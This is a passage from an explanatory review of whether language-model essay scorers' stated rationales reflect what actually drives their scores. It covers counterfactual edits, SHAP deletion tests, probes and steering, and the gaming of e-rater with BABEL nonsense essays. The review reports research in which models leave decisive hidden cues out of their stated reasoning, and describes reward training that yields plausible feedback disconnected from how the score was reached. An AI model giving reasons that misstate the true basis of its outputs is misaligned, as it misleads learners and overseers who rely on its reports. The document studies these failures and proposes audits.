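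The last column of the table concerns the feedback. After scoring an essay, GPT-4 Turbo wrote comments on its organisation, language use and conventions. Three trained annotators compared the comments on the original and altered versions, without seeing the essays, and judged whether they could detect the change. The eight changes shared 200 pairs of comments, or about 25 each, so the percentages are rough.

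Shuffling the whole essay lowered GPT-4 Turbo's scores, but the annotators could detect the shuffling in only about five of 25 pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the learners' original essays were imperfectly organised, so the model recommended better organisation for both versions. That advice may have been sound in both cases, but a comment that appears whether or not the sentences are in order can't explain why the shuffled version scored lower.

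For the other changes, the feedback was more informative, but a detectable difference shows only that the edit changed the comments. The annotators did not check whether each essay's feedback identified the property that most affected its score, which is what a learner would want to know. GPT-4 Turbo also gave the score before it wrote the feedback, so the comments could not have influenced the score.

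The edits need checking, because changing one property of an essay often changes others. Wang and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each altered essay was to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. ELLIPSE essays with their errors corrected averaged 0.94, but those rewritten in more complex language averaged only 0.75. For example, one learner's plan to "save up and work hard to get money" became an ambition "to accumulate sufficient capital". More complex language raised the scores given by Llama 3 70B, with no examples in its prompt, by 1.63 points, about three times as much as correcting all the errors did. Some of that rise could have come from changes in content. Newer models have long since replaced all of these scorers, so the method is now more interesting than the figures.

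### SHAP attribution

When a rationale quotes particular sentences, the natural test is to delete them. The auditor then needs something to compare the quoted sentences with. Researchers often use SHAP, which divides a score among the parts of a response by estimating how much each part adds to it, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could be added.

For example, a scorer might give a two-sentence response 4 points in full, 2 with only sentence A, 1 with only sentence B, and 1 with neither. Sentence A adds 1 point if it comes first and 3 if B is already there, so its SHAP value is the average, 2. Sentence B adds nothing if it comes first and 2 points if A is already there, so its value is 1. The two values add up to 3, the difference between the scores of the full and empty responses.

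In general, for a response with a set *N* of *n* sentences, the value of sentence *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where *f*(*S*) is the score of a response containing only the sentences in *S*. Twenty sentences have more than a million possible subsets, so software normally estimates the values from a sample of them.

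### Deleting the sentences that a model cites

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, used deletion to compare SHAP with sentences that language models picked themselves. They used 6,005 transcripts of 15-minute segments from primary-school mathematics lessons. An expert had rated each segment from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. They trained eight BERT-like networks on 4,775 of the segments and tested these networks and nine language models on the other 1,230.

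SHAP ranked the sentences for each network. The language models received numbered transcripts and had to list the ten sentences that mattered most. The researchers then deleted the top ten sentences one by one, scoring the transcript again each time. They also swapped the lists, so that each scorer lost sentences that another model had picked. This table gives the average fall in score after ten deletions, with a minus sign for a rise:

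| Scorer | Deleting sentences picked by SHAP | Deleting sentences picked by language models |
|---|---|---|
| **BERT large** | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| **ALBERT base** | 0.22 | 0.01 or less |
| **DeBERTa large** | 0.05 | less than 0.01 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 1.28 to 1.44 | 0.39 (own picks) |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −0.57 to 0.13 | 0.17 (own picks) |
| **Mistral Small** | −0.16 to 0.05 | 0.03 (own picks) |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP gives more faithful explanations than language models do. The difference is clear for the three BERT-like networks, but the comparison is uneven because SHAP analysed the network that gave the score, while the language models had no access to it. The result is a good warning to companies that score with one system and have a language model write the explanation, but it has little bearing on whether a language model can explain its own scores.

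Deleting the SHAP sentences moved Qwen3's scores more than three times as far as deleting the sentences Qwen3 had listed, even though the SHAP sentences came from the BERT-like networks. Qwen3's list had apparently missed much of what affected its scores. However, Bueno and colleagues report that language models' scores often jumped after the first SHAP sentence was removed and then stayed about the same. One sentence from fifteen minutes of teaching seems unlikely to be worth a whole point, so some other difference between the original and shortened transcripts may have contributed. Removing a single random sentence in the same way would help test this.

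The results were closer when each scorer lost only the sentences from its own list. Deleting ten SHAP sentences lowered the score by an average of 0.18 across the eight networks, and deleting ten self-selected sentences lowered it by an average of 0.17 across the nine language models. Qwen3's score fell by 0.39, the most of any of the 17 scorers. Removing random sentences of similar length had much less effect on most of the scorers tested, so the language models' lists did contain some information about which sentences affected the score. But they shared only one or two sentences out of ten with SHAP's lists.

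These averages can also hide effects. Deleting an example of poor teaching should raise the score, and deleting an example of good teaching should lower it. If a model lists some of each, the changes can cancel out, making the list look unimportant even though every sentence on it affected the score. Averaging the size of each change, regardless of direction, would avoid this.

Another weakness is that the scorers were inaccurate. The best trained network had an average error of 0.96 points, the same as if every segment had been given one fixed score, and the best language model had an average error of 1.02. What changed these scores is therefore weak evidence of what would change the scores of an accurate system.

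### Why deletion may favour SHAP

A deletion test measures how much the score changes when the chosen sentences are removed. SHAP chooses sentences by estimating nearly the same thing, so it has an advantage on this test. A language model asked for the most important sentences might reasonably list those that best illustrate the quality of the teaching, which are not always the ones whose removal changes the score most.

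Deletion can also miss a real cause. If an essay makes its best point twice, deleting either sentence may leave the score unchanged, even though the point was the main reason for the score. And deletion can't test a rationale that says the essay has no conclusion, because there is no passage to delete.

A shortened text may also read oddly. Bueno and colleagues acknowledge that removing sentences disrupts the conversation in a classroom transcript, and suspect that this affects language models more than the other scorers. An auditor can reduce this problem by rewriting the cited sentences instead of removing them. If the rationale is that two sentences are off topic, an editor can replace them with relevant sentences of the same length and quality of language. This takes more work, but it tests the stated reason.

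### When reasons and scores merely go together

Some studies compare rationales with scores without changing the responses. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six GPT and Llama models score more than 5,000 essays and explain each score. They used another program to count how often each explanation praised or criticised a trait. They then trained a statistical model to predict the score from these counts, and used SHAP to find which counts mattered most to the prediction.

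On one set of 1,569 school essays, the pattern depended on the model:

| Scorer | Strongest predictors of its scores (average size of SHAP value) |
|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | Criticism of conventions (0.29), criticism of style (0.27) |
| **GPT-4.1** | Praise for ideas (0.61), praise for organisation (0.26) |
| **GPT-5 mini** | Criticism of style (0.32), praise for ideas (0.31) |

Across the data sets, more praise generally went with higher scores and more criticism with lower ones. Mathew and colleagues infer that the feedback reflects the logic behind the scores. That goes too far, because their statistical model used only counts from the feedback and nothing from the essays. A scorer could give long essays high scores and then praise the ideas in any essay with a high score. Praise for ideas would then predict its scores very well, even though length alone had determined them.

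The results are still useful for planning an audit. It could start with ideas for GPT-4.1 and style for GPT-5 mini, improving that trait in some essays and leaving the others alone. The results also offer an easy way to find contradictions, since a very positive rationale beside a very low score is worth checking.

Comparing a model's reasons with a human rater's is even less informative. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song used emails written by 30 American college students of Chinese. Seven language models and a certified rater scored each email from 0 to 6 and gave reasons. The researchers converted each rationale into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the vectors were. A value of 1 would mean that two vectors pointed in the same direction.

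They write that the rationales were consistently more similar when the scores matched, but their tables contradict this. For six of the seven models, average similarity was higher when the model's score was one point away from the rater's than when the scores were the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, averaged 0.62 when it was a point off and 0.57 when it matched. Some of these averages are based on about a dozen emails, and one on a single email, so the safest reading is that there was no clear relationship between matching scores and similar rationales.

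The models that scored most like the rater did not give the most similar reasons either. GPT-4o had the highest agreement with the rater's scores, with a QWK of 0.86, but its rationales had a similarity of only 0.45 when the scores matched. OpenAI o1 had a QWK of 0.66 and a similarity of 0.60. Hua and colleagues had rationales from only one human rater, so they could not measure how similar two people's rationales normally are. The reasons human raters give may also not be the actual reasons for their scores.

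### Writing the reason before the score

Most language models write one word at a time, and each word can depend only on what comes before it. If the score comes first, the explanation cannot have affected it. Asking for the explanation first means it could affect the score, and many developers hope that it will also make the scores more accurate.

The gain in accuracy from reasoning first is doubtful. In *Lessons Learned in Assessing Student Reflections with LLMs*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) had a small Mistral model score students' short comments on their lectures from 1 to 4 for specificity. They tried eight prompts, each with and without an instruction to reason first. Reasoning first improved agreement with human raters for three prompts, reduced it for four and made no difference for one. The best QWK was 0.624 without reasoning and 0.607 with it.

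Corsi and colleagues also varied how the models reached a score. Some prompts asked for an immediate mark, some for an assessment of several aspects first, and others for a weighing of the evidence for and against a grade. This choice accounted for about a third of the variation in error between prompts for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but had no significant effect for Gemini 3 Flash. The best combination of model and prompt used an immediate mark at two universities and deliberation at the third. These results therefore don't justify assuming that reasoning first will help a particular system.

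Elaraby and Litman tested whether a model's explanations influence its scores. They took 400 explanations that had led to correct scores and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to justify a wrong score. Given these misleading versions, the Mistral model got 93 per cent of the scores wrong. They conclude that its explanations strongly influence its scores.

This is good evidence that the model uses the explanation, but it may use only a small part of it. In the published example, the original explanation ends with the claim that the comment "scores a 3", and the rewritten one ends with the claim that it deserves a 4. The model could have copied the number and ignored the rest. A better test would remove any mention of a score from both versions. Even then, other factors might have determined the score before the model wrote the explanation, which would then only convey that score.

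### Research on models' stated reasoning

Researchers have studied this problem more widely in the reasoning that models write before they answer questions, known as chain of thought. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on language models that judge summaries, reviews some of the main results. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often relied on hidden cues to reach an answer but left them out of their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that newer models trained to reason at length also seldom mentioned a hint, even when it had clearly influenced the answer.

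The hint experiments are counterfactual tests of a factor the rationale does not name. A researcher asks a question with and without the hint, sees whether the answer changes, and then looks for the hint in the stated reasoning. The same design would work for essays. An auditor could add a note saying that a previous rater gave the essay a 5. If the score rises and the rationale discusses only the evidence and structure, the rationale has left out a cause of the score.

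Other researchers interrupt the model's reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* cites work by Lanham and colleagues that tracks the answer a model would give at earlier points in its chain of thought, and work by Lewis-Lim and colleagues on when reasoning guides an answer and when it describes one the model has already reached. An auditor could ask a scorer for a score before it writes its rationale and again after each sentence. If the score is 3 every time, the rationale probably did not help to produce it. The rationale might still describe the causes of the score correctly, and the auditor would have to alter the essay to find out.

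These studies show that fluent reasoning can omit a decisive cause, but not how often this happens in essay scoring, where there may be no single hint and many properties each affect the score a little. Another approach is to intervene inside the model. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) did this by steering 25 open-weight models while they scored essays.

### Training feedback to be plausible

Developers increasingly train language models to write better feedback, and the training can improve the feedback without making it more faithful. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes feedback on an essay and then gives the essay a score. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

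In one version, the reward depended only on how close the score was to the human one. The other version used

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{score}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{feedback}}$$

where λ sets the importance of the feedback. To calculate the feedback reward, another language model judged the comments against a checklist. The full checklist has 166 items, on matters such as whether the feedback covers the rubric and cites evidence from the essay. These were the results:

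| | Agreement with human scores (QWK) | Feedback quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| **Reward for score only** | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| **Reward for score and feedback** | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| **GPT-5.5, for comparison** | 0.56 | 0.83 |

Rewarding the model only for its scores made them far more accurate but made the feedback worse. On one essay question, feedback quality rose from 0.64 to 0.70, then fell to 0.43 while score agreement kept improving. Jin and colleagues plausibly suggest that the model first used its feedback as a step towards the score, then learned to predict the score from the essay without it.

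Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained a version that gave only a score, and its QWK was 0.8036, compared with 0.8043 for the version that wrote feedback first. So the feedback was unnecessary for accurate scoring. It could still have affected individual scores in the model that wrote it, since the experiment compared two separately trained models.

Adding the feedback reward restored the quality of the comments but did not tie them to the score. The judge's instructions are to evaluate only the explanation and to "ignore the score the AES [automated essay scoring] system assigned". The "Faithfulness" part of the checklist concerns whether the comments are true of the essay. A model could therefore earn the full reward with excellent comments that don't reflect how it worked out the score.

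This is a reasonable way to train a writing tutor. Learners benefit from accurate, specific comments wherever they come from. Jin and colleagues found that the checklist matched an expert's preference in 40 of 43 pairs of comments. But it would be a mistake to present those comments as the reasons for the score.

*FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) connects feedback with the score, but only through the rubric. For each trait, the system selects from eight candidate comments based on whether they refer to the essay, suggest useful revisions and follow from the rubric's description of the score. This last criterion favours comments that suit a typical essay at that level, even if the actual essay got its score for some other reason. Chu and colleagues then trained scorers on the selected comments, and these scorers give each trait score before the feedback on it.

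To train for faithfulness, developers would need a reward that depends on how the score changes when the essay changes. For instance, they could revise an essay as the feedback suggests and reward the feedback if the score rises more than it does after an unrelated revision. They would need to keep the scoring model fixed during this training. Otherwise, it might learn to raise the score whenever an essay follows its feedback, whether or not the feedback was good.

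### An invented audit

Suppose that a language model has scored a large set of essays from 1 to 6, and that in 120 cases its rationale blames organisation and doesn't mention vocabulary. Editors make two new versions of each essay. One has better organisation, and the other has the original organisation but better vocabulary. The auditors score both versions, and also score the unchanged essay a second time:

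| Version | Scores that rose | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged essay, scored again** | 12 | 10% |
| **Better organisation (named in the rationale)** | 30 | 25% |
| **Better vocabulary (not named)** | 27 | 22.5% |

The developer could truthfully report that repairing the problem named in the rationale raised the score in 25 per cent of cases, but this figure would overstate the support for the rationales. Ten per cent of the scores rose without any repair, and some of the others probably rose because almost any improvement helps with this scorer. Only the remaining increases could be evidence that the rationale identified the reason for the score.

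Comparing the success rates of the two repairs is more informative, because chance and general improvement affect both. If the rationales had identified what most lowered each essay's score, repairing organisation should have raised the score far more often than repairing vocabulary. It did so in only three more essays out of 120, or 2.5 percentage points. A learner who followed the rationale and worked on organisation would have had almost the same chance of a higher score by working on vocabulary instead.

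Even the small gap may be due to chance. Since each essay received both repairs, the uncertainty depends on the essays for which only one of them worked. Say that 15 scores rose after both repairs, 15 only after the organisation repair and 12 only after the vocabulary repair. The standard error of the gap is then

$$\frac{1}{120}\sqrt{15 + 12 - \frac{(15-12)^2}{120}} \approx 0.043$$

or 4.3 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −6 to 11 points. The audit can't exclude a modest advantage for the named trait, but it does make a large one unlikely. If repairing organisation had raised 66 scores, the gap would have been 32.5 points, and the rationales would have looked much better.

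The comparison is fair only if the repairs are about equally thorough. Lightly changing the organisation but completely rewriting the vocabulary would favour vocabulary, so independent readers should rate the size of each improvement without knowing what the rationale said. Whole-number scores can also miss a repair that brings an essay closer to a 4 without getting it there. Averaging several scores for each version would detect more of these gains.

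A small gap has two possible explanations. Organisation and vocabulary may both have lowered these scores, while the rationales mentioned only organisation. Or the model may write "poor organisation" about all sorts of essays, as GPT-4 Turbo seemed to do in Wang and colleagues' study. To decide between these explanations, the auditors can repair organisation in another 120 essays with similar scores whose rationales did not criticise it. If only 14 of those scores rise, organisation did matter more in the essays criticised for it. If about 30 rise again, the model's remarks about organisation carry almost no information about why an essay got its score.

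## Testing rubric criteria inside a language model

Counterfactual tests work on any scorer. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also examine how the model calculates the score. If the reason given for a low score is poor grammar, they can look for something inside the model that tracks grammar, alter it, and see whether the score changes.

### Activations, probes and steering

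A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers, which each layer then adjusts. These intermediate values are called activations. The activations at the end of a grading prompt, just before the model writes its score, can carry information about the whole essay.

A probe is a simple model that reads a property from activations. It is usually a linear formula,

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_k w_k h_k$$

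where *h* is the list of activations at one layer. Researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* using essays with known scores, and leave the language model itself unchanged. If the probe then predicts the scores of new essays, the activations contain information about those scores.

A probe may find information in a model's activations that the model does not use to score an essay. For example, a model trained on ordinary text probably registers whether an essay has British or American spelling, and a probe might read this correctly even if spelling has no effect on the score. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, therefore separate three claims: that information can be read from the activations, that altering the activations changes the verdict, and that the model used the information to reach its verdict. Their experiments support the first two claims but do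 not settle the third.

Steering means adding a direction to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The direction *v* might be the average difference between the activations for grammatical and ungrammatical essays, and α sets how strongly the activations are shifted. The model then finishes its calculation with the altered activations. If the score rises, the direction can influence the score. But steering can also produce activations that no real essay would, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that direction.

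### Reading essay scores from activations

Probes can predict essay quality fairly well. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted them to six chat and reasoning models and tested them on essay questions not used in training. With Qwen3 8B, the average QWK was 0.65, against 0.60 for the best earlier system. The comparison isn't fair, as the researchers acknowledge. They fitted a separate probe to each of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, and reported the head that did best on the test essays. One model has 1,024 heads. They also found that different traits had different directions in the models' activations.

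Zuo, You and colleagues (2026) found in *From Texts to Scores* that information about essay quality could be read from inside eight models, using English and Portuguese essays. Such results make it plausible that a language model contains information about the criteria in a rubric, but not that its scores depend on that information.

### The 25-model study

Huang, Wang and Hsieh combined probes with steering in *Inside the Scorer*. They used 25 open-weight models from 14 families, with 0.13 to 10.3 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models scored 75 responses to BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English for college students. Each response already had an overall human score.

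For every layer of every model, the researchers fitted a probe to all but one of the responses to a task, predicted the score of the one left out, and repeated this for each response. The table gives the share of the variation in human scores that the probe explained (R²) at each model's best layer:

| Task | Responses | Average length | Mean peak R² | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
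| **Short answers** | 21 | 47 words | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
| **Emails giving an opinion** | 24 | 117 words | 0.63 | 22 of 25 |
| **Essays** | 30 | 214 words | 0.77 | 25 of 25 |

They shuffled the human scores 1,000 times to estimate what chance would produce, and corrected for choosing among many layers. Shuffling does not rule out essay length as the explanation. If longer responses tended to score higher, a probe that read only length would also predict the real scores better than the shuffled ones. Comparing the probes with a word count would help test this explanation.

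The information also faded before the model gave its score. R² typically fell by about a third between the best layer and the last one. In 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, the last-layer probe did worse than guessing the average score.

### Finding a direction for each criterion

BESTEP's rubrics use six criteria: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument. Four of them apply to each task. The responses had no human scores for the separate criteria, so Huang and colleagues created their own contrasts by having Llama 3.3 70B damage 26 high-scoring responses on one criterion at a time. This produced 104 degraded versions. In one grammar version, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give".

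Two trained raters compared each degraded response with the original. They knew the response had been damaged on one criterion, and both identified the intended criterion in all 104 cases. This shows that the damage was recognisable, but not that everything else stayed the same. One misspelled version, for example, also lost some capital letters.

The researchers found a direction for each criterion by subtracting the average activations of the degraded versions from those of the originals. They then measured how similar the directions were, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and corrected for noise. Argument relevance and grammar had a similarity of −0.10, grammar and vocabulary 0.49, and vocabulary and cohesion 0.61. The criteria therefore had partly separate directions in the emails and essays, but not in the short answers, where grammar was indistinguishable from spelling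 and punctuation. Imperfect edits may explain some of that overlap.

### Steering the matching and mismatched criteria

The researchers next steered the models while they scored the degraded responses. A response with damaged grammar might get a push along the grammar direction, which matches the damage, or along the vocabulary direction, which doesn't. The outcome was the expected score,

$$E = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

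where *p* is the probability the model gives to score *k*. If a model gives 60 per cent to a 3 and 40 per cent to a 4, its expected score is 3.4. This measure can detect a push that is too weak to turn a 3 into a 4.

Five of the six directions raised the scores of responses damaged on the same criterion, by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points. The sixth, argument relevance, had no detectable effect, although it was one of the most distinct directions. But overall, the matching direction raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0036 to 0.0117), which is about 2 per cent of the average size of the matching effect.

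Several checks looked for a larger advantage that noise, overlap or weak models might have hidden:

| Comparison | Advantage of the matching direction | Share of the matching effect |
|---|---|---|
| **All directions** | 0.007 points | 1.7% |
| **Most reliably measured quarter of directions** | 0.065 points | 8.3% |
| **Component shared by all criteria removed** | 0.006 points | about 5% |
| **Overlap between the two directions removed** | 0.013 points (could be zero) | about 4.5% |
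| **Seven models that agreed best with human scores** | 0.011 points | 1.9% |

The advantage was larger for the most reliable directions, which suggests that noise hid some of it, but it was still modest. Once the component shared by all the criteria was removed, the remaining directions no longer raised scores and did about as badly as random directions, which lowered scores by 0.10 points.

Another control used the direction the probe had learned from the human scores. This direction raised the models' scores by 0.13 points on average, less than the criterion directions did at every strength tested. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the largest effect. The models' scores may therefore depend more on surface features than on the information about quality that the probe detected.

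### Why separate criteria could fail this test

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have one shared control with several handles, not a separate control for each criterion. The tiny advantage of matching is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the models gave only an overall score. Imagine an engine like e-rater, which calculates grammar and vocabulary separately and adds them up. A push of fixed size on each feature might have these effects:

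| | Response with damaged grammar | Response with damaged vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| **Push on grammar** | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| **Push on vocabulary** | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The matching pushes add 0.3 and 0.2 to the score, an average of 0.25, and so do the mismatched ones. Matching therefore has no advantage, even though the engine keeps the two criteria separate. It would help only if fixing a weakness raised the score more than improving a strength, perhaps because good vocabulary has little room to get better.

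A more direct test would be to ask the model for separate grammar and vocabulary scores and check whether the grammar direction moves the grammar score more than the vocabulary score. The loss of effect when the shared component is removed is better evidence for a single control. However, students wrote all the originals and Llama wrote all the degraded versions, so the shared component may partly reflect Llama's style. Having Llama rewrite some responses without making them worse would show how much of the component reflects its style.

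The paper also lists the study's limits. Commercial scorers are usually larger than these models and have had further training. The base models agreed only modestly with the human raters, with a median correlation of 0.41, and none reached 0.8. Each direction came from just 5 to 12 pairs of responses, and all the models used the same grading prompt.

### Merged criteria or human halo?

If the models do have a single control, they may be merging criteria that the test keeps separate, or they may be reproducing human scoring, in which trait scores also rise and fall together, partly because of the halo effect. Huang and colleagues can't tell which, because the human raters gave these responses only overall scores.

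They propose collecting human scores for each criterion and correcting the correlations between those scores for random error. Such error may have made New Zealand's human trait scores look more distinct than they are. Corrected correlations close to 1 would be consistent with the models resembling human raters, while much lower ones would suggest that the models merge the criteria.

The degraded responses could provide an even better test. Human raters who didn't know which criterion was damaged could score every criterion, and so could the models. If damaged grammar lowered the raters' vocabulary scores as much as the models', the models would be behaving like human raters. If it lowered only the models' vocabulary scores, the models would be merging criteria that human raters keep separate. The models would have had to pick up any halo effect from their general training text, because nobody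 had trained them on BESTEP scores.

### Scorers trained on particular traits

An engine trained separately on each trait might learn more distinct criteria. Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023), in *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, examined four such networks, for organisation, main idea, support and language. They grouped neurons whose activations rose and fell together across essays, then looked for correlations between these groups and essay features.

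The networks differed in sensible ways. Of the feature groups that matched the organisation network's activity, 41 per cent concerned the rhetorical relations between parts of the text, such as contrast or evidence, compared with 23 per cent for the main idea network. The language network had the largest share of matches with word lists. But activity in all four networks also correlated with simple statistics, most clearly the number of paragraphs.

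These results show what correlated with the networks' activity, but not what affected their scores. For example, some groups of neurons appeared to match the demographics of the students' schools, but certain essay questions were answered only at certain schools, so the networks may have been responding to the topic. A correlation of only 0.2 also counted as a match. In the smallest comparison, with 72 essays, about 9 per cent of unrelated pairs would have reached that threshold by chance.

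*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) has the same difficulty. It found that the features associated with a network's scores for conventions corresponded poorly to the rubric. The network may have relied on broader qualities that accompany correct writing, or the researchers' simple measures of grammar and mechanics may not have captured what the network used. The paper rightly treats the mismatch as a reason to investigate rather than proof that the scorer is invalid.

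### Instruction-tuned models as judges

Instruction-tuned models are closer to the systems people use for grading, but most research on how they work internally covers tasks other than essay grading. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied five of these models on tasks such as judging grammatical acceptability, comparing sentences and rating reviews. Much the same small set of components was involved across the tasks. Switching off this set ruined the models' judgements, but in four of the five models it generally damaged factual knowledge less than switching off a random set of the same size.

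Other components turned the judgement into the required format. When the researchers copied activations from a prompt that produced a high rating into one that asked for a category, Qwen2.5 7B changed its verdict at least 99 per cent of the time on several tasks. Gemma 3 27B did so 97 per cent of the time on one task and less than 1 per cent on another. If essay scorers work in a similar way, a rationale could describe the judgement accurately but leave out what happened when the model turned it into a number.

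Steering can also test causes that a rationale is unlikely to mention. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, and found directions in the model's activations that corresponded to these cues. Pushing the activations along these directions shifted the scores of unaltered answers, and pushing them the opposite way restored the scores of altered ones. Random directions had about a tenth of the effect. The same directions also helped to predict which altered answers would lose points on three new sets of questions. Given one answer that lost points and one that did not, a predictor that used the directions identified which was which 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 per cent for a predictor that used only the text.

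Probes of a judge's activations sometimes agree with people more often than the judge itself does, but not on every task. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on pairs of answers chosen so that the worse one looked better. The judges agreed with people only 46 per cent of the time, while probes of their activations agreed 85 per cent of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still agreed 69 per cent of the time. But the probes had no advantage on two tasks in which the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, as essay scorers usually do.

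### What each kind of test can show

If shuffling an essay's paragraphs leaves its score unchanged, the model may have failed to detect the disorder, or it may have detected it without using it in the score. A counterfactual test can't separate these explanations, but a probe that finds the disorder represented inside the model would rule out the first. The developer could then concentrate on how the model uses the information. Researchers can also run a probe on every essay without editing any of them, so it is an easy way to flag scores that need checking.

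Changing the response works even on closed commercial models. It also measures how much a real revision would change the score, which is what matters to a learner. A learner can't tell from a push of 0.3 points along a "grammar" direction whether correcting four verbs would help.

The two methods would be most useful together. Suppose a rationale attributes a low score to poor organisation, and the essay scores a point higher after an editor reorganises it. Researchers could score the reorganised version again while steering the model's activations back to their original position along the organisation direction. If this removed most of the gain, and an equally strong push in a random direction did not, that would be good evidence that the revision raised the score by changing the model's representation of organisation. If the score stayed high, the gain probably came from something else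 the editor changed.

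## What gaming shows about stated reasons

Gaming a scoring engine is a crude counterfactual test of it. If an essay without an argument gets top marks, the engine doesn't require a good argument for them, and a comment praising that essay's argument is wrong. A good argument might still affect the scores of essays that have one, which researchers can test by, for example, scrambling a coherent essay and scoring it again.

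### Experts against e-rater

In 2001, ETS researchers Powers, Burstein and colleagues published *Stumping e-rater®*, which reports the results of an open invitation to trick an early version of e-rater. The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and specialists in writing assessment. They answered questions from the GRE, a test for admission to American graduate schools, after reading a description of e-rater's techniques and the cue words it looked for. The researchers asked for some essays that would score higher than they deserved and others that would score lower. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer intended, scored the essays on the same 1-to-6 scale as e-rater.

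| Writer's prediction | Essays | Correct predictions | Correct, and off by at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **E-rater's score will be too high** | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| **E-rater's score will be too low** | 24 | 10 | 6 |

Half-point gaps could easily be due to chance, so the last column is safer to rely on. The most successful trick was repeating the same paragraphs several times. Essays with faulty logic also did well if they used relevant words and complex sentences.

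E-rater's scores correlated at about 0.4 with each reader's, while the two readers' scores correlated at 0.82. On ordinary essays, in which good writing and the measured features usually occur together, e-rater had agreed with human readers about as well as they agreed with each other.

The experiment compared scores, not feedback, but its results rule out some explanations that could have been given in feedback. If an essay with faulty logic got a high score, sound reasoning was not the cause. In response to the results, ETS changed later versions of e-rater to flag repetitive essays and send them to human raters without a machine score, according to its 2014 summary of the study.

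### Nonsense essays and the comments on them

Defenders of automated scoring replied that expert writers might fool an engine but students could not. Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this in 2014 with a program less intelligent than any student. He explains in *BABEL Generator* that the program turns a few keywords into pages of grammatical-looking gibberish. One essay begins, "Careers with corroboration has not, and in all likelihood never will be compassionate".

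Perelman and three students submitted BABEL essays to ETS's GRE practice website, where e-rater scored them. Of 38 scores, 16 were the maximum of 6, 18 were 5 and four were 4. Length seems to have helped, since 14 of the 21 essays of at least 950 words got a 6 but none of the seven under 700 words did.

The site's comments also praised the top-scoring essays for "a clear and insightful position on the issue" and a "well-organized analysis". These comments read like a standard description of a top essay, so the site probably attached them to any essay that scored 6, which would mean that the score determined the stated reasons.

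Another scoring product, MY Access!, did no better with its trait scores. The education blog Curmudgucation (2014) reports that MY Access! gave a BABEL essay about privacy 5.4 out of 6, including strong marks for "focus and meaning". The essay had no meaning, so that trait score must have come from something other than meaning.

ETS's site rejected only one BABEL essay, which was 1,071 words long. The notice listed several possible faults, such as being off topic, and added that the essay was too long to score accurately. The essays that got a 6 were just as meaningless, so the site probably rejected this one for its length.

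These results are strong evidence about the comments but weaker evidence about cheating, because they come from a practice site where no person read the essays. In the real GRE, a human rater also scored each essay.

### How ETS detected BABEL essays

ETS later built a detector for BABEL essays, which Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) describe in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5 and flagged none.

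Yet e-rater's own features already showed that something was wrong. Cahill and colleagues compared the nonsense with real essays that had received similar e-rater scores. For each feature, they calculated

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{BABEL}}(x) - F_{\text{real}}(x)\right|$$

where *F*(*x*) is the share of essays with a value of *x* or less. *D* is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For vocabulary sophistication, it was 1.00 on all five tasks. Every BABEL essay used rarer words than every real one.

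E-rater rewarded these essays anyway because it adds up weighted features. Imagine an engine that gives vocabulary and word length a weight of 0.15 each and coherence a weight of 0.10. A nonsense essay might be three standard deviations above average on the first two and three below average on coherence. Together, these features contribute

$$0.15 \times 3 + 0.15 \times 3 - 0.10 \times 3 = 0.60$$

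so the long, rare words more than make up for the incoherence. Human raters seem to work differently. In another study in ETS's GRE compendium, they appeared to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater used linear weighting. A rater with the rule "no high score without a clear position" won't relent because the vocabulary is impressive.

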